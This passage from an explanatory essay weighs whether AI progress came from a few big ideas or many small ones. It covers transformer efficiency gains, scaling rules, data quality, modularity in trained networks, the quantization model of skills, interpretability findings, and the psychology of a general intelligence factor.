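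The second-largest gain came from replacing a rule that many developers had followed since 2020, which made networks too large for the amount of text they learned from. The 2022 replacement, known as Chinchilla after a DeepMind model, increased network size and the amount of text together. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets. Everything else they counted contributed a factor of about 2.6, for a combined gain of roughly 3,360-fold.

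Because these gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. If one idea makes training 100 times more efficient and another makes it 10 times more efficient, the first gets two-thirds of the credit for the thousandfold gain. By this measure, the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 percent of the reconstructed gain, the corrected rule for 16 percent, and everything else for 12 percent.

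These percentages are less certain than they look, because the largest networks in the experiments had only 29 million weights. A small error in how fast the transformer's advantage grows would change the 352 a lot, but the two largest changes still accounted for most of the improvement when the researchers varied that growth by a quarter. The reconstruction is also smaller than the earlier 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small improvements could explain the gap.

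Whether the transformer is one idea is also debatable. Its designers combined attention, which researchers had used for translation since 2014, with shortcut connections between layers from 2015 and a way of keeping numbers in a stable range from 2016. The result can be seen as one large step in design, taken in 2017, or as several smaller discoveries that worked very well together. Either way, the ideas take little code, since Karpathy could fit them all into a file of 200 lines.

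### The case for many small steps

The public NanoGPT speed contest looks quite different. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight chips. In May 2024, a program by Karpathy took 45 minutes. By January 2025, contestants had cut the time to under three minutes through 19 successive records, and they have gone well below that since. None of those 19 records cut the time by more than about a third, and the average cut was about 13 percent.

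The contest starts with a transformer and keeps the task small, so it leaves out both the largest improvement Gundlach and colleagues found and most of the benefit of ideas that work better at larger scales. Its results are compatible with theirs, because a field could get one large improvement from a new design and then many small ones from refining it.

Many of the small steps reduce the computation needed for training but barely lengthen the program, because they replace something instead of adding to it. For example, a newer method of keeping a network's numbers in a stable range leaves out one of the old method's two steps. Muon, a method of adjusting weights that produced one of the early records, takes a few dozen lines of code. The Chinese company Moonshot AI found that Muon needed about half as much computation as the usual method, and then used a version of it for a model with a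 trillion weights.

Better data may have contributed more than either kind of step. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small networks on combinations of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer text reduced the computation needed for a given test score 12-fold and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold, and the two gains were mostly independent.

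Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the models mattered less. They think this work mainly made it possible to use more computation, by keeping training from failing on huge networks and thousands of chips. Careful selection of text may also matter less as networks grow, because a large network has room for mediocre text as well as good text. They compare early models to small sailboats, whose cargo must be chosen carefully, and newer ones to container ships. Their experiments were too small to test whether selection matters less in larger networks.

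The dispute depends partly on what "better data" consists of. Some of it comes from general filters, such as a small network that learns which pages improve a model's scores, and a short program can train such a network. But *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) points out that newer models have also been trained on vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests. It suggests that Llama 2, a model from 2023, probably contains more information than the much newer Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests. Part of the measured progress therefore comes from choosing which subjects to train models on. If developers have to make that choice separately for every field, and pay experts to write the material, they are supplying detail field by field, much as the many-tools view expects, though in the data rather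 than in the learner.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers it possible that most software progress came from better data, and much of the rest from a handful of ideas that help at large scale. If so, "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for software progress.

### What has driven the newest models

These experiments mostly concern models from before 2024, when laboratories spent much less on reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, discusses later models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He says that progress in algorithms has dominated the growth in what models can do in recent years, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. According to *backslashN's Shortform*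 (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic staff confirmed that this total includes reinforcement learning.

Kaplan separates the first stage of training, learning to predict text, from the reinforcement learning that follows. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same error at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the company's o3, which had more reinforcement learning, but scored 137 against o3's 149. So reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability even when text prediction barely changes. The models ran under different test settings, so the comparison between the OpenAI models is less exact.

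Some recent progress also came abruptly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. We would expect such a speedup if a few ideas matter a great deal.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines a second change, in how well OpenAI's models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Their error has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did in the previous four years. One or two new ideas could also explain this, but so could better data or much larger training runs, and outsiders can't tell which. According to Radar Digital, measures of ability haven't shown a matching speedup.

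### Do citations measure contribution?

Hanson told AI Impacts that AlphaGo was a larger jump than average, but no larger than the occasional jumps in the previous 70 years of computing. He also argued that a big idea usually needs many smaller ones before it works, so its benefits arrive gradually. His most concrete measure of an idea's size is the number of citations its paper receives.

The results of Gundlach and colleagues can be used to check this measure for a few ideas. The 2017 transformer paper and the 2014 paper on Adam, the usual method of adjusting weights, each have well over 100,000 citations. The transformer's estimated advantage at 2023 budgets was 352-fold, while the choice of method for adjusting weights made less than a twofold difference in the experiments. The Chinchilla paper has only a few thousand citations, but its correction produced a larger gain than Adam.

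People use Adam to train nearly every kind of network, and its citations reflect that. This confirms that citations measure how widely researchers use an idea, not how much it improves a particular system. Citations also miss much useful work. Muon first appeared as code and a blog post, and companies rarely publish how they choose their data. Citation counts are therefore weak evidence that the gains in AI came from many small ideas.

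Hanson's point about supporting ideas holds up better. The transformer became 352 times as efficient as the LSTM only when budgets grew enormously, and developers could use those budgets only because of many improvements in chips, numerical methods and distributed computing. The benefit of a single design arrived gradually over six years. Progress that looks smooth can therefore depend mainly on one idea, and that idea may look unremarkable in a small experiment.

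It can also make yearly rates misleading. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of ever-larger transformers seems to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an earlier transformer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the distortion is small in AI companies' own figures, because the companies probably measure progress every few months, before budgets have grown much. In his hypothetical example of two models a year apart, the usual calculation gives a gain of about 3.3 times and a corrected one gives 2.5.

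### Would another architecture do as well?

The transformer's newest rivals don't do much worse than it does, which suggests that the transformer may not have produced most of the gain. Mamba, a 2023 design, returns to a fixed-size summary like the LSTM's but has a better method for selecting what to keep. In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained a transformer and a second version of Mamba, each with 8 billion weights, on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. Mamba matched or beat the transformer on many tests. It did worse when it had to copy from the text or look something up in it, such as one person's number in a long phone book.

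This weakness has a mathematical reason. A random seven-digit number takes about 23 bits to store, so a summary of a million bits can't hold more than about 43,000 such numbers, however well the network learns. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. In 2023 Simran Arora and colleagues found that 82 percent of the difference in error between transformers and some other rivals came from how well they recalled things mentioned earlier in the text.

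Adding a little attention fixes most of the problem. A third network in the Nvidia study used attention in only about 7 percent of its layers and beat the transformer on all twelve standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. In October 2025, Moonshot AI reported a similar result for Kimi Linear, which uses full attention in one of every four attention layers. It outperformed an otherwise matching transformer trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens and needed up to 75 percent less memory for the text it was processing.

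Architecture may matter little once a network can store information, look it up and learn from a lot of text. This would support the simple-learner view, because a method that works in several forms doesn't depend on one elaborate design. But the LSTM also loosely met that description, and it fell far behind the transformer. Published rivals are also a selected group, since researchers seldom publish designs that they couldn't get to match the transformer.

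Similar scores can also hide large differences. Some of a model's error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict every word a person will write. Gundlach and colleagues put that part at 1.9 in their experiments. If two designs have errors of 2.0 and 1.95, their total errors differ by only 2.5 percent, but the second has half as much avoidable error. At the rate the researchers measured, halving the avoidable error by adding computation alone would take about 1,700 times as much computation. At the faster rate in the Chinchilla study, it would still take about 90 times as much.

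The other interpretation is that all these designs share a limit. They learn from similar text by predicting the next token and making small adjustments to their weights, so a weakness in that method would affect them all. Their need for data may reflect such a weakness. A child hears at most about 100 million words by age 13, while DeepSeek-V3 learned from roughly 100,000 times as much text. The comparison exaggerates the gap because children also see, touch and act, but changing the architecture has so far done little to reduce the gap. If Byrnes is right that a simpler and more efficient method is still undiscovered, comparing designs that all learn the same way would provide little evidence of it.

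## Do trained networks divide themselves into modules?

Before training, a language model's layers share one design and its weights are random numbers, so no part of it is for French or arithmetic. If training alone specialises parts of the network, a mind can have many specialised parts that nobody designed. Modules in a trained network are therefore compatible with a short learning program. The evidence against such a program would be a module that broad competence requires but that engineers have to build in because training never produces it.

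Researchers disagree about what a module in a network is. Most look for specialised parts with few connections to the rest, according to Kvalsund and Lepperød, but others mean a single unit repeated many times, like Mountcastle's columns. Copies of one unit can do different jobs simply because they receive different inputs, so a division of labour doesn't show that the parts were different to begin with. In some simulated robots, for example, many copies of one small network control the body, and a copy can change its role after the robot loses a limb.

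### How researchers look for modules

One method looks for groups of neurons with many connections inside them and few between them, which is Simon's near-decomposability. The usual score, called Q, is the share of connections that fall inside the groups minus the share expected by chance. If a network splits into two equal groups and 90 percent of its connections are inside them, Q is 0.4, because random connections would put about 50 percent there. In 2021 Daniel Filan and colleagues found that trained networks were typically easier to divide into groups than untrained ones, and often easier than random networks with the same mixture of strong and weak connections.

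This method can miss modules that share neurons. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes the common assumption that a network's internal state is a sum of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each concept it currently represents. Each vector has its own direction and usually involves many neurons. A space with 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 directions at exact right angles, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles, since two random directions typically overlap by only about 3 percent. A network can therefore represent more concepts than it has neurons, as long as few are active at once. Researchers call this superposition. Two functions could be almost independent and still use all the same neurons, and a map of the connections between neurons wouldn't separate them.

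Researchers can also switch off some units and see which abilities get worse, but other parts of the network may compensate. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer at a time from a language model and found that a later layer often made up for some of the loss.

To deal with superposition, researchers train a second network to rewrite the activity of the first as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, and researchers can trace how some features activate others on the way to an answer. In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. This isn't a count of the model's parts, because researchers choose the length of the list in advance, and a longer list tends to split broad features into narrower ones. Tracing also misses whatever the list leaves out. When Jack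 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced features in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, they got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Why modules arise

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005) showed that modules can evolve when goals change in certain ways. They used a computer to evolve small circuits made only of NAND logic gates. One goal was to detect whether exactly one input was on in each of two pairs. With this goal fixed, evolution produced circuits without clear modules. They then switched the goal every 20 generations between requiring this in both pairs and requiring it in at least one. The circuits now developed a separate module for each pair and adapted to each switch within a few generations.

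A modular circuit has an advantage because it can keep eight of its ten or eleven gates when the goal changes. Checking each of the two pairs takes four NAND gates, and combining the results takes two more for "and" or three more for "or".

Changing goals don't always make networks more modular. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated an evolutionary contest between hosts and parasites, in which the host's target kept alternating. Modularity didn't increase under any setting tried, even when only half of the relevant genes took part in the contest.

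Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a cause of modularity that doesn't require changing goals. Connections in brains take up space and use energy, so natural selection should favour fewer and shorter ones. The researchers evolved small networks to detect whether both the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image contained an object. In one set of 50 trials, selection favoured accuracy alone. In another, it also favoured less wiring, though wiring affected selection only a quarter of the time. The goal stayed the same for 25,000 generations.

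| Result | Accuracy only | Accuracy and a connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Accuracy of the median network | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt in the other direction | 222.5 | 12 |

The results on adaptation come from further trials that started with networks that were already perfect. Clune and colleagues suggest that penalizing connections improved accuracy because it left fewer connections to adjust. They also found perfect networks that weren't modular, so selecting for accuracy alone didn't favor modules. On a different task, which required combining information from all eight pixels, the penalty still made networks more modular, but by a smaller amount. A network can therefore have modules even when its task has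 no natural parts.

A later study, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), found that a connection cost also led networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy. Without the cost, the networks did not evolve a hierarchy even when the task had one.

Whether a network becomes modular also depends on how mutations change its connections. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, found that mutations that add random numbers to connection strengths rarely produce modules. Mutations that multiply the strengths by random numbers do, if the goal has separable parts. Multiplication leaves unneeded connections close to zero. For example, multiplying a strength of 0.01 by 1.5 gives only 0.015, while adding 0.5 gives 0.51.

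All these networks were tiny, and simulated evolution shaped them, but gradient descent can respond to the same pressure. In 2023 Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark trained small networks in the ordinary way but added a penalty for long connections, and the networks divided into visible modules on tasks that had separable parts. Such a penalty takes only a few lines of code and contains no information about the task, so a short learning program could easily include it.

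### What researchers find in language models

Some of the best evidence for specialised parts comes from a test that neuroscientists use to locate language areas in the brain. In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues gave 18 language models ordinary sentences and lists of meaningless words, then picked out the units that responded much more to the sentences. Disabling these units, at most 1 percent of the total, severely damaged the models' performance on language tasks, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen units did not.

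The researchers used similar tests to look for units specialised in reasoning and in understanding other people's beliefs, and found such units in some models but not in others. This makes it less likely that every competent model needs a separate part for each of these abilities. The result for language is less surprising than it would be in a brain, because a language model does nearly everything through text.

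Training doesn't always separate functions that the brain keeps apart, such as reading and writing. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares the table of numbers a language model uses to take in tokens with the table it uses to choose its output. On a scale from 0 for unrelated tables to 1 for identical ones, Pythia models score between 0.23 and 0.35, far above what separate random tables would give. GPT-2 scores exactly 1 because its designers made it use one table for both purposes. These scores cover only the network's input and output tables, and the two functions could be either more or less separate in the processing between them.

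In mixture-of-experts models, engineers create the divisions, called experts, and training determines what each one does. Mistral examined its Mixtral model, which has eight experts in each layer, and found no clear division by subject. Texts on biology and philosophy went to much the same experts, and the choice of expert depended partly on grammar and layout, such as the indentation in code. OLMoE, an open model with 64 smaller experts per layer, showed more specialisation in areas such as code and scientific papers.

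Languages are a useful test because a designer might give each one its own module. In 2025 Lucas Bandarkar and colleagues gave several mixture-of-experts models the same texts in many languages. The early and late layers used different experts for different languages, but the middle layers used similar sets of experts across languages. A model also tended to perform better in a language if its middle layers used a similar set of experts for that language and for English.

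Lindsey and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the model used shared features for smallness and for the idea of an opposite, and separate features determined the language of the answer. When they replaced the activity for "opposite" with activity for "synonym", the model gave a synonym in each language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

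A general training method produced this division without anyone designing it, as the simple-learner view predicts. The parts also resemble the tools Hanson describes, since an operation for finding opposites is useful in every language and on every subject.

Anthropic also reports that training gave Claude a kind of workspace, which holds ideas that don't appear in the model's output. Someone designing a modular mind might have expected to build such a shared component by hand.

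Researchers can use sparse networks, in which most connections are missing, to test whether penalizing connections has the same effect in language models. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. In some networks, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers then looked for the smallest part of each network that could do a simple job, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These parts were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

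Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. Clune's networks, by contrast, got better at their task when connections were penalized. Part of the difference is that AI chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers, so leaving out a connection saves little or nothing. Ordinary training therefore puts much less pressure on a network to save wiring than evolution put on the brain.

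### Does ability consist of separate skills?

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a network's abilities consist of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which the network has either learned or not. They call these units quanta and compare them to the agents in Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. A quantum might be a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list.

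The proposal would explain why average error falls smoothly as models grow, even though some abilities appear suddenly. Suppose the kth most commonly needed skill is needed in text with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α). If a network has learned the n most common skills, its avoidable error comes from the rest, whose total frequency is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. Each new skill brings a sudden improvement on a few examples, but the average over thousands of skills looks smooth.

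In the Pythia models, error fell as the models got larger, at a rate that implies an α of about 0.083. If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model ten times as large would have about 17 percent less avoidable error. Halving the avoidable error would take about 4,200 times as many skills. On this account, a very capable model needs a very large amount of learned content because most of the remaining skills are rare.

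To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues created a task with 500 subtasks, some of which came up much more often than others. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd number of 1s. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average error fell smoothly. This shows that learning separate skills can produce a smooth curve, but the researchers had built those skills into the task.

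They then looked for quanta in the smallest Pythia model. For 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, they calculated how a small change in each weight would affect the prediction. They grouped tokens with similar results, assuming that predictions sensitive to the same weights use the same mechanism. Many of the 400 groups made sense, including one for continuing sequences of numbers.

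If the theory is right, the sizes of the groups should fall with rank at a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The two are compatible only because the measurement is so rough. If the slope really were −1.24, a tenfold increase in network size would remove 42 percent of the avoidable error, compared with 17 percent for a slope of −1.08.

The grouping method also assumes that each prediction depends on a single skill, which the researchers think is probably untrue. For most tokens, predictions improved at several model sizes. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

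A language model's prediction can depend on several skills at once. To detect them separately, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the combined movement of all the weights during training into separate directions and measured how much each direction reduced the error on each example. A sudden improvement along one direction can reveal a skill even if the example also depends on other skills.

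Kangaslahti and colleagues tried this on a model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their overall error curves revealed the different digit positions. Separating the directions also revealed the skill of carrying a digit. They found interpretable groups in a model trained on English too, and concluded that a smooth average hides many sudden improvements.

But performance can improve suddenly even when the underlying mechanism develops gradually. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that models gradually learned useful internal features before they abruptly mastered a task.

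Other work has found problems with treating the skills as independent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the original model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how fast error falls with more training. The paper's alternative model, in which learning one skill leads to learning the next, seems to match published results more closely. According to *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), the quanta that researchers extract from models often don't correspond to skills people can interpret.

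*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) revised the proposal to include connections between skills. In this version, a skill's priority depends on the share of examples that need it, divided by how difficult it is given what the network has already learned. For example, learning to square a number makes it easier to learn the eighth power, which is squaring three times.

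Suppose one example in ten needs a basic skill with a difficulty of 1, and three in ten need an advanced skill with a difficulty of 6. The basic skill has a priority of 0.1 and the advanced one 0.05, so the network learns the basic skill first and can then build on it. If nine examples in ten need the advanced skill, its priority rises to 0.15, and the network learns it without the basic skill.

Minniti and colleagues found this pattern in small networks trained on pairs of logic tasks, in which the answer to a basic task could help with an advanced one. When the advanced task came up 1.1 times as often as the basic one, networks learned the basic task first. When it came up five times as often, they mostly learned the advanced task first, apparently by a shortcut. The tasks were the same in both cases, so the mix of examples determined whether the network built on a reusable part.

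They also trained a small transformer to write numerals as English words, identified candidate skills from its training, and assembled those skills into a simpler model that behaved much like the transformer. Nobody has done anything comparable for a whole language model.

If the proposal is roughly right, Hanson and Yudkowsky are both partly right. A capable network would contain a very large number of skills, most of them rarely needed, and one short training method would have produced them all.

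### Two networks that draw the same skull

Even if training produces parts, they may not be good ones. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a point's position and outputs its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and the software bred new networks from their choices. The researchers gave the other network the same layout and used gradient descent to train it to copy the picture.

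The two pictures look identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the evolved network, the left-right symmetry of the skull appears in the early layers, and different neurons represent the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth wider or make one eye wink, and the result is still a skull. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only in the final layer, and changing any weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

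Kumar and colleagues call the trained network fractured, because it handles one idea with several unconnected mechanisms, and entangled, because those mechanisms interfere with things they shouldn't affect. They compare it to a badly written program full of copied and pasted code. They hypothesize that ordinary training makes large models fractured and entangled too, and that this limits how well the models deal with unfamiliar problems.

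They found some signs of this in language models. GPT-3 correctly counted three pencils, two pens and four erasers as nine things, but it counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten all three times it was asked. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh items in a list of numbers but not in a list of words. Researchers who examined a network trained on the board game Othello found many separate rules about particular squares, where a person would use one rule for the whole board.

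The Othello result is the most convincing of these because it comes from examining the network's internals. GPT-3's wrong answer about geese could mean that it had two ways of adding, or that it had one and sometimes supplied it with the wrong numbers. GPT-4 no longer makes that mistake, which could mean that it has a single mechanism for adding or that it has learned more special cases. Kumar and colleagues accept that we can't tell which from the answers alone.

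Studies of how networks add numbers give mixed evidence on whether they reuse what they learn. In 2021 Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to add two separate pairs of numbers and found that they learned addition separately for each pair. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of its last digit, 5. Kumar and colleagues count this as a collection of rules of thumb. But Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in quite different texts, such as when the model had to work out the year of a journal from its volume number. A fractured network should lack this kind of reuse.

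The skull is also an unusual test, because a network that draws only one picture benefits little from reusing anything. A language model benefits more. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 22 tokens per weight, so keeping a separate copy of arithmetic for each subject would waste much of its capacity. Kumar and colleagues say that training one network on a great many skulls might lead it to learn symmetry, but they haven't tried it.

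Gradient descent may not have caused the fractured network either. When researchers earlier gave Picbreeder's evolutionary method existing pictures as fixed targets, it produced networks with many more neurons and connections than the original networks. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning matters more. The ancestors of the evolved skull were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls. A language model, however, is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, and may learn a separate kind of arithmetic for calculus. The shortcuts in Minniti's experiments make this explanation more plausible.

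If they are right, the remedy would matter for the debate. They think people could never work out the best order for all the training data by hand, because it would take billions of decisions, such as whether to teach toasters before ovens. A method that let a network skip material it isn't ready for, or reorganise what it has already learned, might need only a short addition to the learner. If the only remedy were a separate expert-designed course for every subject, training would need much more human-made detail.

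### Why a complete explanation is so hard

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work inside, said that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, which can help people notice unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning without a full explanation. Neel Nanda, who leads similar research at Google DeepMind, describes his team's move to more practical goals in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

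A system can be hard to describe even if it is simple, so the difficulty of giving a complete account of a trained network doesn't show that a mind is a mass of details. Turing wrote a short program for the Manchester computer whose replies gave hardly any clue to its rule. A simple method can be just as hard to see in a network's weights. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues examined a small transformer that had learned to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They found that it treated each number as a rotation around a circle and added the angles, using formulas from school trigonometry. Once they knew this, they could describe the method in a few lines.

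The difficulty of explaining a model also doesn't show whether it has modules. The Linux kernel is highly modular, but someone with only the 1s and 0s of the finished program, without names or comments, would take a very long time to find the modules. A network without modules could be equally hard to explain, because every part would depend on every other. Researchers might also have found most of the parts in a language model and still be unable to list millions of them and describe how they interact.

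A short program that behaved like Claude would show that the behaviour is simple, but researchers' failure to write one so far proves little. Even a proof that no such program exists would show only that what Claude has learned is complex. The program that trained it could still be short.

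## Is general ability one thing or many?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. He gave the example of chess, where computers beat everyone because people can't remember enough positions to search the possible moves properly.

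Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that the brain's architecture, like that of large AI models, could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that people had invented chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, even if they may play it imperfectly.

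The next year, LeCun and three co-authors made the case at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people adapt very well to the kinds of task that mattered in human evolution and poorly to most others, and don't notice because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards. They reply to Hassabis that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they think is far from obvious, it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

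That is true, but it proves little, as with the No Free Lunch theorems, because nearly all possible problems have no pattern to learn. Chess is a better example because it can be learned, yet people play it badly. But people also wrote the programs that beat Magnus Carlsen, so whether people are bad at chess depends on whether they may use tools they have made.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with limited resources does better by concentrating on a few tasks. If it divides its energy among more and more tasks, each one's share approaches zero. But this assumes the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose each of 100 jobs takes 11 hours to learn from scratch, and 10 of those hours are spent on skills every job needs, such as reading. One generalist could learn all 100 jobs in 110 hours, the time needed to train ten specialists. If the jobs had just one hour in common, the generalist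 would need 1,001 hours, hardly less than the 1,100 a hundred specialists would need.

The value of specialising depends on how much different tasks share. Goldfeder and colleagues point to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which succeeded by concentrating on one problem. They conclude that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry. Mathematics has since provided an example on the other side, because Claude, which found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is a general model that also writes software and answers everyday questions. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that such models specialise internally, but both sides of the older debate already accept that learned content has specialised parts.

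Their position on the learner is mixed. They agree with Sutton about the limits of built-in knowledge, and they want to judge AI by how quickly it learns new tasks, which tests the learning method. But they call the brain a "system of systems" and doubt that any single system will adapt as people do. Current models seem weak by their standard. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game. By July 2026, there was little evidence that the models learned from experience.

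### The general factor in people

Psychologists have argued about whether ability is one thing since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He measured this with correlations, which are 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Marks in classics had a correlation of 0.83 with marks in French, and 0.66 with the ability to tell musical notes apart. Researchers have found positive correlations in nearly every set of mental tests since. To explain the pattern, Spearman proposed that every test measures a general ability, which he called g, plus something specific to that test.

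Suppose many people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and block puzzles. The correlation is 0.56 between vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.48 between vocabulary and puzzles, and 0.42 between arithmetic and puzzles. A test's loading is its correlation with g. If g is the only thing the tests share, the correlation between any two of them should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles fit exactly, since 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

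Squaring a loading gives the share of the variance, or spread, in a test's scores that g accounts for. Here the shares are 64, 49 and 36 percent, an average of about 50 percent. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40 to 60 percent for real intelligence tests, so this average is typical.

Three tests can't show that Spearman was right, because some set of three loadings will nearly always fit three correlations. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings, so his theory could fail to fit them, and it does fail on larger sets of tests. Verbal tests, for example, correlate with each other more than g alone would predict. Most psychologists therefore now believe in several broad abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability, with g above them.

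Many studies use a simpler method called principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. For the three tests above, the first component captures 66 percent instead of 50, because this method doesn't exclude the variance specific to each test. Even if the tests had nothing in common, the first component would capture at least a third of the variance with three tests, and at least 20 percent with five.

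### How many parts can produce one factor

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that g could appear without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small units, and how good a person is at one is unrelated to how good they are at another. The vocabulary test uses a random 640 of them, arithmetic 490 and puzzles 360. Vocabulary and arithmetic share about 314 units. Dividing 314 by 560, the square root of 640 × 490, gives a correlation of 0.56. The same calculation gives 0.48 and 0.42 for the other two pairs. All three match the earlier figures, so a thousand unrelated units can produce the same correlations as one general ability.

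*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a review by Krakauer (2026), reports that general factors from quite different sets of tests rank people in almost the same order, with correlations above 0.95. Thomson's model also predicts this, so the result does not prove that g is a real thing in the brain. Any large set of tests will use most of the model's units, so two such sets will largely measure the same ones.

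Critics of Thomson's model objected that some very narrow tests load highly on g, and that brain damage sometimes affects only one ability. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, aren't sure that the evidence for these objections is solid. They prefer another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out separate and help each other grow. For instance, a child with a larger vocabulary can follow harder arguments, and following them teaches the child new words.

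In their model, genes and environment set a limit for each ability, but other abilities can help it grow past that limit. Suppose each of two abilities stops growing when it reaches its own limit plus a quarter of the other's level. A child with limits of 10 for both vocabulary and reasoning will reach about 13.3 in each. Another child, with limits of 10 for vocabulary and 20 for reasoning, will reach 16 in vocabulary and 24 in reasoning. The second child has a better vocabulary because their reasoning is better. If the two limits are unrelated and vary equally across children, the final abilities will have a correlation of 0.47.

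Van der Maas proved that when all the abilities help each other equally, the mutualism model predicts exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. In that case, test data from one age can't distinguish the two models, but changes with age might. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that mutualism predicts weak correlations in young children, whereas g seems stable from the age of three. Van der Maas and Kan replied that Gignac's main premise was wrong.

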